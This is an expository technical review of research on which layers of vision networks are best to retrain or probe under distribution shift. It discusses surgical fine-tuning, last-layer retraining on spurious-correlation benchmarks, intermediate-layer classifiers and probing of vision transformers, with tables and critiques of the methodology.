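The depth at which features become specific can also depend on a network's width. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, studied small networks with four hidden layers that calculate the electric potential around a charge, which was in a different place for each task. The first layer was the most general and the fourth usually the most specific, much as in image networks. A transplant experiment and a direct measure of the layers' similarity gave consistent results. However, the third layer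 was highly specific in narrow networks and quite general in moderately wide ones, so the middle layers of two networks may differ considerably in how general they are.

### Retraining one block at a time

The transplants keep the lower layers and replace the upper ones. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, also tested keeping the upper layers and retraining lower ones. For each block of layers in a trained network, they retrained only that block on a small labelled set from the new domain and compared the result with retraining the whole network.

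The test sets differ in what changes from the training data. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C corrupt the images with blur, noise, frost and similar effects. Living-17 and Entity-30 keep the same class names but change what the classes contain, so "vegetables" might include different vegetables in training and test. CIFAR-Flip uses the same images with swapped labels (label 0 becomes 9, and so on). In Waterbirds and CelebA, the training data contain a spurious cue, such as water behind most of the waterbirds, that no longer predicts the label in the new data.

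| What changes | Dataset | Best part to retrain | Accuracy, best part only | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | CIFAR-10-C | First block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Image quality | ImageNet-C | First block | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Members of each class | Living-17 | A middle block | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Members of each class | Entity-30 | A middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Labels | CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |
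| Link between cue and label | Waterbirds | Last layer | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| Link between cue and label | CelebA | Last layer | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Retraining only the best block often beats retraining everything by just a small margin, and on Living-17 the difference is within the margin of error. Lee and colleagues had little data from the new domains (1,000 images for CIFAR-10-C, for example). Retraining everything on so few images can overwrite useful features, which partly explains why retraining less works better. The advantage of retraining only the first block on CIFAR-10-C shrank as they added data. The more interesting result is that the best block to retrain moves from the bottom of the network to the top as the change between domains moves from the pixels to the labels.

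Lee and colleagues found the same pattern without labels, using a method that adjusts a network on each test image so that it gives a confident, consistent answer for several altered copies of the image. When the adjustments accumulated over the corrupted ImageNet pictures, adjusting every layer lowered accuracy from 46.5 to 1.8 per cent, while adjusting only the first block raised it to 49.0 per cent.

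### Why an early repair points to early damage

Noise in a photograph of a horse disturbs the first block's responses to edges and colours, and every later block has to work with those disturbed responses. If retraining the first block alone restores the accuracy, the noise had spoiled only the input to the later blocks, not their features. Their weights haven't changed, so they must still be able to turn good input into the right class.

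Lee and colleagues proved a simple version of this for a network with two layers. The network computes *f*(*x*) = *v*·φ(*Bx*), where *B* holds the first layer's weights, *v* holds the last layer's, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the new images are *Ax*, where *A* is a change that can be undone, such as a change in brightness. If we replace *B* with *BA*⁻¹, the first layer computes

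*BA*⁻¹(*Ax*) = *Bx*,

and the last layer receives exactly what it did before. Retraining the last layer may not work. If *A* reverses the sign of every input and all the values in *Bx* were positive, they all become negative, φ turns them into zeros, and no choice of *v* can recover the information.

When the labels change instead of the images, retraining the last layer can work where retraining the first layer fails. If the correct output is multiplied by a number *t*, replacing the last layer's weights *v* with *tv* solves the problem. Retraining only the first layer fails if *t* = −1 and all the weights in *v* are positive, because the network can't produce a negative output whatever the first layer's weights *B* are.

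Real networks have more layers, and a block might make up for damage that happened somewhere else. Lee and colleagues checked this by damaging a network in a known place. They added noise to the weights of one part of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then retrained each part in turn. The accuracies were:

| Damaged part | Retrain block 1 | Retrain block 2 | Retrain block 3 | Retrain last layer | Retrain everything |
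|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 33.7% | 87.8% |
| Block 2 | 27.7% | 92.6% | 59.7% | 34.8% | 91.9% |
| Block 3 | 27.2% | 46.6% | 92.1% | 62.0% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 37.4% | 61.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 91.3% |

Retraining the damaged part always works, but retraining block 3 repairs damage to the last layer just as well, so a successful repair does not always show where the damage is. It is better evidence for the first block, because retraining that block repaired only its own damage and never got above 37.4 per cent when the damage was higher up. If real corruptions behave like this, the success of retraining the first block on blurred and noisy pictures is fairly good evidence that blur and noise do their harm near the input.

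This is a problem for the argument about intermediate layers, at least where corruptions are concerned. The top-layer features were not too specialised to cope with the new images, since they worked again once their input was repaired. Nor would it help much to read a frozen network at an intermediate layer, because that layer is also above the damage. (The disturbance might grow on its way up, in which case a lower layer would have some advantage, but this experiment doesn't measure that.)

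The results for changed class members also fit poorly with the idea that middle features transfer best. We might expect such features to need the least retraining, yet retraining a middle block worked best. The idea could still hold, because the noise experiment suggests that the middle block may have been compensating for features just above it. On Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining the final classifier was enough, so the features evidently still separated the useful cue from the spurious one, like those of the network in the zebra example that keeps stripes and grass apart.

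### Vision transformers and mixed changes

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision transformers, and in one case it was clearer. They divided a CLIP model into four main blocks and tested it on Living-17. Retraining the third block gave 86.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.3 per cent for retraining everything and 72.6 per cent for retraining only the last layers.

They also tested two datasets with natural changes. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, with differences in lighting. Retraining the layer that first processes the image patches worked best there (95.6 per cent, against 87.5 for the last three blocks). FMoW contains satellite images, and the new images came from Africa, where buildings differ in shape and spacing. Retraining the last three blocks worked best on this dataset (44.9 per cent, against 36.0 for the patch layer).

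These differences depended partly on the training method. When the Camelyon17 model was trained with AdamW, an optimiser that usually suits transformers better, it scored 96.2 per cent on the new hospital without any retraining, so there was hardly any loss of accuracy to trace to particular layers. Scores after retraining ranged from 95.0 to 96.9 per cent, depending on the layers chosen.

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, asked where retraining should begin in six recent vision transformers. They left the blocks below a chosen point unchanged and adapted all the blocks above it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights. Averaged over nine tasks, the best starting point was early, about a quarter of the way up in two DINOv3 models and a tenth of the way up in an AIMv2 model. Adapting only the last few blocks worked badly.

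As in the 2014 result, the bottom of the network is worth keeping and much of the rest needs to change. But DINOv3 and AIMv2 were not trained to predict class labels, so their later layers can't have specialised in a list of training classes as AlexNet's did. Many of the nine tasks also involved geometry, such as estimating depth or finding edges, rather than recognising objects. The later layers may have needed to change because the task was different, even if their features would have transferred well to a new kind of image.

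Some changes are spread across the network. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. Adapting only the output layer and the normalisation layers, which rescale the features, was no better than training from scratch. Getting the full benefit of pretraining required retraining the whole network.

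In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) tested single and combined changes on five models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They retrained one component at a time and measured how far its weights moved, relative to their original size. Changes in tint, contrast and noise moved the vision component's weights most, reworded instructions moved the language component's weights, and new objects moved the weights of both the vision component and the one that produces actions. This pattern was the same in all five models. However, how far weights move is only an indirect sign of where retraining is needed.

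Then they applied all the changes at once. In the largest model, putting the full budget of trainable weights into the most affected component gave a success rate of 56.1 per cent. Spreading the same budget evenly gave 62.4 per cent, and dividing it by each component's estimated need gave 73.4 per cent. Going from photographs to sketches also changes several things at once, so it is probably closer to this combined case than to a little added noise. If so, there may be no single depth at which a network's features stop working on drawings.

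## Last layer against earlier layers when the classes stay and the images change

Lee and colleagues found that retraining the final classifier was enough on Waterbirds and CelebA, where a spurious cue stops predicting the label. Researchers who got similar results in several other experiments concluded that the last feature layer already contains most of what a network needs to cope with such changes. Uselis and Oh (2025) disputed this in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning images from a changed domain). They trained classifiers on earlier layers, and these often did better than classifiers on the last layer. Because the classes stay the same, all these experiments address the question of new domains more directly than the transplants between halves of ImageNet do.

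### Retraining only the classifier

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto landscapes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird's habitat in 4,555 training images and doesn't in 240. A network that classifies by background can therefore have high average accuracy, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where the network does worst.

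Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on these images, starting from ImageNet weights. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent. When they put the test birds on plain grey backgrounds, it rose to 93.7 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Another network, trained without any birds on the wrong background, scored 38.4 per cent on the ordinary test images but 94 per cent on grey. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their classifiers gave the background too much weight.

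The obvious remedy is to keep the features and replace the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting:

1. Freeze the trained network and discard its classifier.
2. Take images that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from every group.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to the output of the last feature layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
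4. Repeat this on ten random subsets and average the weights.

Over five runs, retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1 per cent of the training images, so gender is a spurious cue. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, because background and gender help on images like the training ones. Retraining more of the network on the same images gave worse results on Waterbirds, with 90.7 per cent when the whole last block was retrained from scratch and 35.6 per cent when the whole network was.

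Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether training methods designed to avoid spurious cues produce better features. One such method, group DRO, concentrates training on the group with the highest error. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6 per cent, against 68.8 for ordinary training. The advantage disappeared when both networks were given new classifiers (90.0 against 91.1). A probe for the background on the ordinary network's last feature layer also had a worst-group accuracy of about 91 per cent, so that network had kept information about both the bird and the background.

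Waterbirds is an easy test of features, though. Izmailov and colleagues put a new classifier on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and it reached 88.2 per cent on Waterbirds. CelebA is a harder test. Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.1 per cent there with the same method, 15 points less than with features trained on CelebA's faces.

A change of background is also a narrow kind of domain shift. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, used PACS, VLCS and two other benchmarks with several domains each. They trained a ResNet-50 on all but one domain (for example, on photographs, paintings and cartoons), froze its features, and fitted a linear classifier to images from every domain, including the one left out. This breaks the rules of domain generalisation, as they admit, but it tests whether the features are good enough.

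Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than that of the best methods that do not cheat. It was usually close to that of a network fully trained on every domain, though a gap of about 5 points remained on a few domains. Features from a network trained only on ImageNet did poorly in the same test, so the number of available features alone does not explain the result.

Finding good weights without images from the new domain is harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a method that first rescales each domain's features to a common spread. On PACS sketches it scored 76.7 per cent, against 74.9 for an ordinary classifier on the same features, but the difference is within the margin of error.

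The last layer does not always retain enough information about the class. Kirichenko and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the class in 99.5 per cent of the training images. The network's worst-group accuracy was zero. Training a new classifier on the last layer's features raised it to 80.4 per cent, well short of the 94.5 per cent that the network reached when colour and class were unrelated. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data this method can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious cues.

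These experiments show that the last feature layer is often good enough, but not that it is the best layer, because none of them included a classifier on an earlier one.

### Classifiers on earlier layers

Uselis and Oh froze trained networks and fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer. They then picked the earlier layer whose classifier did best on shifted images and compared it with the last feature layer.

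The experiment has two versions. In one, the classifiers train on shifted images, much as in deep feature reweighting. In the other, they train only on the network's original training data, and the shifted images serve only to choose the layer and the training settings. (The paper calls these "few-shot" and "zero-shot", but the classes do not change in either.)

The most striking results come from the version without shifted training images. These are the worst-group accuracies, including those for MultiCelebA, a variant of CelebA with several spurious cues:

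| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiCelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own | 74.9% | 46.9% | – |
| New, on the last feature layer | 79.4% | 56.0% | 20.8% |
| New, on the best earlier layer | 87.1% | 82.0% | 46.0% |

The other datasets change the images in different ways. In the coloured-digit task, the classifier has to say whether a digit is below five. Some training labels are deliberately wrong, and colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, until the test images break the link. CIFAR-100-C corrupts images in the same ways as CIFAR-10-C, but has 100 classes. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renderings, ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and the cue-conflict images combine one object's shape with another's texture. The table gives the advantage of the best earlier layer in percentage points:

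| Dataset | Without shifted training images | With them, ResNet | With them, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 7 | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 2 to 5 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 1 to 3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Cue-conflict images | about 2 | – | – |
| Silhouettes | about 2 | – | – |
| ImageNet-A | 0.91 | – | – |
| ImageNet-R | 0.34 | – | – |

The gains from using earlier layers range from 26 points on CelebA to a third of a point on ImageNet-R. Vision transformers gain little from them when training images from the shifted domain are available, and on CIFAR-100-C the last layer is slightly better.

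Earlier layers help most when shifted training images are scarce. With 3 per cent or less of the available images, the best earlier layer beat the last layer by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. With all the images, its lead shrank to 0.1, 1.1 and 3.2 points.

### What the large gains measure

The earlier layers' leads of 26 points on CelebA and 8 on Waterbirds are weaker evidence than they appear, because much of the gap closes when the last layer gets better training data. In the version without shifted images, the new Waterbirds classifiers train on pictures whose background suits the bird 95 per cent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues had already trained the last layer on balanced subsets of the same training images, with just 56 images per group on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was then 90.2 per cent on Waterbirds, against 87.1 for the best earlier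 layer, and 80.7 per cent on CelebA, against 82.0.

The comparison is not quite fair, because balancing requires a group label for each training image, and Uselis and Oh's classifiers did not use such labels. Still, the last layer evidently had the features for the task, and its classifier weighted them badly because the data was unbalanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by separately varying the balance of the network's training data and of the new classifier's data. Retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the new classifier's data was better balanced than the network's.

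A second cause seems to be memorisation. On CelebA, a new classifier on the last layer reached 80.7 per cent accuracy when trained on images the network had already seen, and 88.3 per cent when trained on new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network without any images from the minority groups, then fitted the classifier to balanced training images, so that the blond men were new to the network. Accuracy rose to 89.0 per cent. The last layer seems to represent rare images from its own training differently from new images of the same kind, so a classifier fitted to the rare training images works less well on the new ones.

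Uselis and Oh mention memorised minority images as a possible reason for the last layer's poor results. If they are right, using an earlier layer does help, but it helps against overfitting, which can happen without any change of domain.

The version trained without shifted images still needs them to choose the layer. Uselis and Oh chose it using the held-out images of each dataset, and reached 87.1 per cent on Waterbirds and 82.0 per cent on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same held-out sets to train and tune a classifier on the last layer, and reached 92.9 and 88.3 per cent. Anyone who has such images, with group labels, would do better to train on them.

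### Which layer wins, and how it was chosen

On all three datasets with spurious cues, the layer just below the last beat the last layer. On Waterbirds it accounts for nearly the whole gain, with 86.7 per cent against 79.4. But in the ResNets of Uselis and Oh, this layer is the output of the final block, and the last layer only averages that output over all positions in the image. Both layers therefore use the same filters, though in ResNet-50 the averaging reduces 100,352 numbers to 2,048.

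Averaging is a linear step, so a linear classifier on the full grid can reproduce any linear classifier on the averages. It can also treat positions differently, for example by giving more weight to the middle of the picture. The Waterbirds result therefore mostly reflects the effect of keeping track of positions, and is weak evidence about features lower in the hierarchy.

CelebA gives stronger evidence that layer depth matters. The output of the second of the ResNet's four main blocks reached 80.6 per cent on it, compared with 56.0 per cent for the last layer.

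For the ImageNet variants, and for the gains with shifted training images in the table above, Uselis and Oh chose the earlier layer by its accuracy on the test images. This favours layers that scored well by chance, which matters most for the small gains. If seven earlier layers were all exactly as good as the last, and chance shifted each measured accuracy independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the seven would beat the last layer by about 1.4 points on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes and large test sets reduce the role of chance. But it could easily account for a lead of 0.34 points on ImageNet-R, though not for the 16.8 points on the coloured digits.

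### The sensitivity score

To explain their results, Uselis and Oh propose that earlier layers react less to a change in the images. They measure this with a sensitivity score, which compares training and test images from the same group, such as blond men. For one layer and one group, the score is

*s* = |1 − *D*(train, test) / *D*(train, train)|.

Here *D*(train, test) is the average squared distance between the features of training images and test images, over all pairs of one training image and one test image. *D*(train, train) is the same average for pairs of training images. A score of 0 means that test images are, on average, as far from the training images as the training images are from each other.

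For example, a layer might have a single feature, with values 9 and 11 for two training images. The squared distances between all pairs, counting each image with itself, are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so *D*(train, train) = 2. If two test images have the values 12 and 14, their squared distances to the training images are 9, 25, 1 and 9, so *D*(train, test) = 11 and *s* = |1 − 11/2| = 4.5. If the test images also had the values 9 and 11, *s* would be 0.

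On CelebA and MultiCelebA, the scores of the minority groups were much higher at the last feature layer than at earlier ones. Uselis and Oh take this to mean that earlier layers are more stable when the domain changes. The formula allows another reading, which becomes visible when we write it in terms of averages and variances:

*s* = |*V*ₜₑₛₜ + Δ² − *V*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ| / (2*V*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ),

where the *V*s are the variances of the features and Δ is the distance between the average training image and the average test image. In the example, both variances are 1 and Δ = 3, which gives 9/2 = 4.5 again. But *s* is also 4.5 if Δ = 0, the test variance is 1 and the training variance is 0.1. In that case the test images have not moved at all. The layer has only packed the training images closely together.

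For the datasets with spurious cues, this second reading is more likely. Only the proportions of the groups change between training and test, so blond men in the test set come from the same source as blond men in the training set, and there is no domain shift within the group. A high score must therefore come from the difference between images the network has trained on and images it has not, which again suggests memorisation.

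The corrupted images allow a cleaner test. Uselis and Oh compared each feature's distribution on clean and corrupted images, all held out from training. The differences were generally smaller at earlier layers than at the last, and layers with larger differences tended to have lower accuracy. This reasonably supports their explanation for noise and blur, but as with the stripe detector on drawings, stability alone is not enough.

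### Depth on corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C also gives the best evidence that depth itself matters. Layers 5, 6 and 7 of the ResNet-18 are the outputs of its second, third and fourth main blocks, and layer 8 is the average of layer 7. Lower layers output more numbers, which might give their classifiers an unfair advantage. Uselis and Oh therefore repeated the test after reducing every layer to 512 features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. The classifiers trained on shifted images in both cases:

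| Layer | Original number of features | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, 512 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 512 | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Layer 6 still leads the last layer by almost 5 points with the same number of features. That layer is a different block with different filters, so the averaging step can't explain the lead. Uselis and Oh also replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, but this improved the last layer by less than a point, too little to catch up with layer 6.

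The retraining experiments did not settle whether reading an intermediate layer helps when noise and blur cause their damage near the input. Layer 6 does help, so probably either the disturbance grows as it passes through later layers, or the last block discards information that would have compensated for it, as compression in late layers would.

However, no single depth works best. The best layer for a given corruption often differed between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

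Later work suggests that the usefulness of earlier layers depends on the size of the shift. Odonnat and colleagues put linear probes on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. They ranked four datasets by the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned network, from 99.2 per cent on flowers to 89.6 per cent on images with speckle noise, and treated lower accuracy as a sign of a larger shift. The final layer did well on the easy datasets, and earlier layers became more useful as accuracy fell. Fine-tuned accuracy is a rough measure of shift, since a dataset can be difficult for other reasons. But Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Layer by layer, module by module* that distribution shift is the main reason deeper layers do worse.

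This may explain the small gains of vision transformers on some datasets, but not on ImageNet-R. The best earlier layer gained almost nothing there, even though going from photographs to paintings and cartoons is a large shift by most standards.

### Whether the winning features are attributes

Uselis and Oh compared layers by depth but did not identify what the features in the best-performing layers respond to, so their results are only indirect evidence about attributes.

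In CelebA, the class, blond hair, is itself an attribute. It depends on colour and texture, which convolutional networks represent mostly in their lower and middle layers, so it isn't surprising that a classifier for it works well on features from a middle layer. Features from the same layer might work much worse for telling horses from elephants. On Waterbirds, an intermediate layer would also represent the spurious background, as it would the grass in the zebra example.

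The coloured digits are the most instructive case because the spurious cue, colour, is plainly an attribute. Colour is easy to read from a network's early layers, so a lack of colour information can't explain their advantage over the last layer. They probably retain the digit's shape in a form that a linear classifier can use, while the last layer has lost part of it. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so training encouraged the network to neglect shape. In the version used by Kirichenko and colleagues, colour matched the class in at most 95 per cent of training images, and the last layer kept enough information about shape for a new classifier to reach at least 91.6 per cent accuracy in the worst group.

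The style shifts are the most relevant test of the idea that attributes such as stripes and four legs carry over from photographs to drawings. If intermediate layers transferred better because they hold such attributes, we would expect a clear advantage on ImageNet-R. The advantage was 0.34 points, even with the layer chosen on the test images. It was larger but still small, at 2 points, on silhouettes and cue-conflict images, where, as Uselis and Oh point out, a network has to rely on cues such as shape.

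## Earlier layers on new classes and distant kinds of image

The paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R show classes that the network was trained on, and earlier layers barely helped with them. Earlier layers might help more when the classes are also new, because the last feature layer then separates the wrong set of classes. Zou and colleagues checked this by training on everyday photographs and testing on pencil drawings and two kinds of cell image, all with new classes.

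### Drawings and cells from one example

Zou and colleagues trained a small residual network with four blocks on 64 classes of miniImageNet. Their test images were:

- pencil drawings of 20 other miniImageNet classes, which are photographs converted to a pencil style, not drawings by hand;
- 363 images of lymphoblasts (immature white blood cells) in three classes;
- 27,558 images of blood cells with or without malaria parasites.

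All three are far from the training classes by the Proxy A-distance, with the lymphoblasts as far away as the drawings.

The test needs no further training. It takes one labelled image from each of a few randomly chosen new classes and assigns every other image to the class whose example has the most similar features. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features. Zou and colleagues averaged each block's output over all positions in the image, so retaining information about position could not give any block an advantage, as it could for the final block on Waterbirds.

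| Test images | Guessing | Fourth (last) block | Third block | Second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil drawings | 20% | 28.19% | 28.35% | 27.21% |
| Lymphoblasts | 33.3% | 60.25% | 60.27% | 60.74% |
| Malaria | 50% | 59.16% | 61.04% | 59.66% |

The third block has a clear lead only on malaria, where it is ahead by almost two points. Its leads of 0.16 points on drawings and 0.02 on lymphoblasts are well within the margins of error. The lymphoblast result is especially doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper the same baseline scores 60.65 per cent, which would put the third block behind the fourth. The margins cover only the random choice of test classes and examples, and retraining the network from different random weights might change the scores by more.

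The paper presents these results as agreeing with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that deeper layers transfer less well. The plain network's layers, however, are better described as about equal, except on malaria. All the scores on drawings are low. A feature that transferred well from photographs to drawings should score much further above 20 per cent than 28, although having only one example per class makes the task hard for any method.

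### Training the middle blocks to separate classes

Zou and colleagues suspected that mid-level features transfer well but do not separate classes well enough. They therefore added a second task to the training, which they call residual prediction. For each training photograph, such as one of a zebra, it works as follows:

1. Take the last block's features *f* and scale them to length 1.
2. Find the other classes (dogs, birds, people and so on) whose weights in the classifier are most similar to *f*, average those weights, and scale the result to length 1. This gives *R*, the best description of the zebra in terms of other classes.
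3. Compute the residual *r* = *f*/cos θ − *R*, where θ is the angle between *f* and *R*.
4. Train the second and third blocks so that a simple linear step can predict *r* from their output.

Dividing by cos θ makes the residual perpendicular to *R*, so it contains only what the other classes cannot describe. Training also pulls *f* towards *R*, but *f* never reaches it. In the best setting on miniImageNet, the squared distance between them stayed at 0.16. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so cos θ = 0.92, the angle is about 23 degrees, and the residual has length tan θ = 0.43.

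Intuitively, a zebra built from other classes might look like a white horse, and the residual would be the stripes. Zou and colleagues did not test whether the residual contains stripes. Their heat maps indicate that the network responds to more of the animal after this training, but not which properties of the animal matter.

| Test images | Fourth block | Third block | Third block's lead before | Third block's lead after | Second and third combined |
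|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil drawings | 28.09% | 29.21% | 0.16 | 1.12 | 29.45% |
| Lymphoblasts | 59.61% | 62.76% | 0.02 | 3.15 | 64.12% |
| Malaria | 61.63% | 63.29% | 1.88 | 1.66 | 63.82% |

The lead grew on drawings and lymphoblasts, but it shrank slightly on malaria images because the fourth block improved there too. With five labelled examples per class instead of one, the combined features beat the plain network's last block by 3 to 7 points.

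These gains are real, but they don't fit well with the original argument that class-discriminative training hurts transfer. The residual comes from the last block and consists of whatever distinguishes one training class from the others, so the middle blocks became better at transfer by learning more class-discriminative information. A middle block may be a better place to keep such information, perhaps because the blocks above it still have to use its output.

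An intermediate version of the training tests the argument more directly. It ties the last block more closely to the training classes by pulling *f* towards the other classes without the prediction step. On lymphoblasts, adding this pull lowered the fourth block's accuracy by 3.6 points and the third block's by 1.7. On malaria, the fourth block lost 0.7 points and the third gained 1.0. Both results suggest that fitting the training classes harms the top of the network most. On drawings, the fourth block was unaffected and the third lost 0.7 points. The drawings show objects like those in the training photographs, so features built around the training classes may still be useful for drawings, although they would not be for cells.

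### Adding earlier features to the last layer

Choosing between layers is unnecessary if a classifier can use several at once. In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) froze networks trained on ImageNet and gave a linear classifier features from every layer. Even after averaging over neighbouring positions, this can produce more than a million features, far too many for the 1,000 labelled images in each task. So they first trained the classifier with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, then ranked the features by the size of their weights and trained a new classifier on the highest-ranked ones.

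Their reasoning starts from fine-tuning, which usually beats a classifier on the last feature layer and changes a network's weights only a little. For small changes, the new output is approximately

*F*(*x*; *w*\*) ≈ *F*(*x*; *w*) + Σ *hᵢcᵢ*,

where *w* and *w*\* are the weights before and after fine-tuning, the sum runs over all features *hᵢ* in the network, and the coefficients *cᵢ* depend on how the weights changed. Fine-tuning thus acts roughly like a weighted sum of features from every layer. The coefficients also vary with the image, so a linear classifier with fixed weights can only imitate this. Even so, Head2Toe matched fine-tuning on average over 19 tasks with 0.6 per cent of the training computation, and did better on the tasks furthest from ImageNet.

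In a simpler experiment, Evci and colleagues added one earlier layer to the last feature layer of a ResNet-50, choosing the layer that gave the best test accuracy on each task. The average improvement was 3.5 per cent. Adding the last feature layer of a second ResNet-50 instead, which gives the classifier the same number of features, fell 1 per cent short of this. A second set of top-layer features therefore provides most of the benefit without any earlier layer.

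The improvement was larger on tasks with a low "domain affinity", with a rank correlation of −0.75. (A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the improvement always falls as affinity rises.) The affinity is the accuracy of a linear classifier on the last feature layer minus that of a network trained from scratch. The improvement is the accuracy with the extra layer minus the accuracy of the same linear classifier. A task on which the last layer does badly, for any reason, therefore has a lower affinity and more room for improvement, so part of the correlation comes from the definitions. Some of the tasks furthest from ImageNet, such as judging distances in rendered scenes, are also ones on which no layer built to recognise objects should do particularly well.

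### Probing every part of fifteen vision models

The largest comparison so far is by Odonnat and colleagues, who trained nearly 90,000 linear probes on 15 frozen vision transformers and 18 datasets. The models have between 22 million and 7 billion parameters and come from four families: supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2. The datasets include flowers, satellite images, aircraft, sketches and microscope images of cells. The researchers trained each probe on images from the same dataset they tested it on, so a high score means that the features suit the new images, not that an old classifier still works on them.

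The standard probe uses the output of the last block, averaged over all patches. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight locations in every block, and the best location improved accuracy over the standard probe by up to 10 points. For the four models with 307 million parameters, the average improvement was 4.4 points in the supervised ViT, 2.4 in DINOv2, 1.8 in AIMv2 and 1.7 in DINOv3.

Depth accounts for only part of this. Moving the probe to the output of the best block recovered 31.9 per cent of the possible gain, averaged over all models and datasets. Probing inside the last block's feedforward step recovered 41.9 per cent, and probing inside the feedforward step at the best depth recovered 78.1 per cent. The best locations were usually in the second half of the network, and the last block was the most common.

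The feedforward step lengthens each patch's list of numbers (often to four times its original length), applies a non-linear function, and shortens the list again. Probing most often works best on the long list just after the non-linear function. A longer list gives a linear classifier more numbers to use, which could itself raise accuracy, so Odonnat and colleagues also probed the equally long list just before the function. In the supervised ViT, that probe scored 64.3 per cent, below both the standard probe (66.0) and the probe after the function (68.2). They conclude that length alone does not explain the gain.

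This control is weaker than it appears. The list taken before the non-linear function is a linear transformation of the shorter one, so its 4,096 numbers contain only 1,024 independent ones, and a linear classifier can't separate any more with them than with the original 1,024. Only the non-linear function makes the additional numbers useful. The comparison shows that lengthening the list without adding new combinations of features doesn't help, but part of the gain may still come from having more features.

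The final feedforward step isn't always a good choice either. It beat the standard probe in 63.7 per cent of the 270 model-dataset pairs, but in the smallest supervised ViT it lowered average accuracy from 61.8 to 55.2 per cent. The standard probe may also be a slightly weak baseline for the supervised models, because their own classifiers use a separate summary token, which Odonnat and colleagues left out to treat all the models alike.

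Odonnat and colleagues, like Uselis and Oh on some datasets, chose the best location by its accuracy on the test images, which favours locations that scored well by chance. A model with 24 blocks has 192 locations to choose from, including the one the standard probe uses, so the gain can never be negative. On a dataset with 1,880 test images, chance alone typically moves a measured accuracy of 80 per cent by about 0.9 points. On Quickdraw, a collection of quick doodles with 34,500 test images, chance moves accuracy by about 0.3 points, which cannot explain the gains of 4 to 8 points there.

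### Difficulty, distance and room for improvement

Odonnat and colleagues found that the gain from the best location rises with "transfer difficulty", with a rank correlation of 0.87. This correlation reflects both depth and place within the block, not depth alone. They define a dataset's difficulty as the standard probe's average error on it, which raises the same problem as domain affinity. If the standard probe is already 99 per cent accurate on a dataset, the gain can be at most one percentage point.

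One way to check how much this matters is to ask what share of the standard probe's errors the best location removes. The following averages use their results for the four models with 307 million parameters:

| Dataset | Images | Standard probe | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 97.7% | 0.4 | 18% |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 97.3% | 1.2 | 44% |
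| DTD | Textures | 80.2% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Painting | Paintings | 75.5% | 2.3 | 9% |
| Sketch | Sketches | 69.0% | 3.1 | 10% |
| Quickdraw | Doodles | 56.2% | 6.6 | 15% |
| RxRx1 | Microscope images of cells | 4.3% | 4.4 | 5% |

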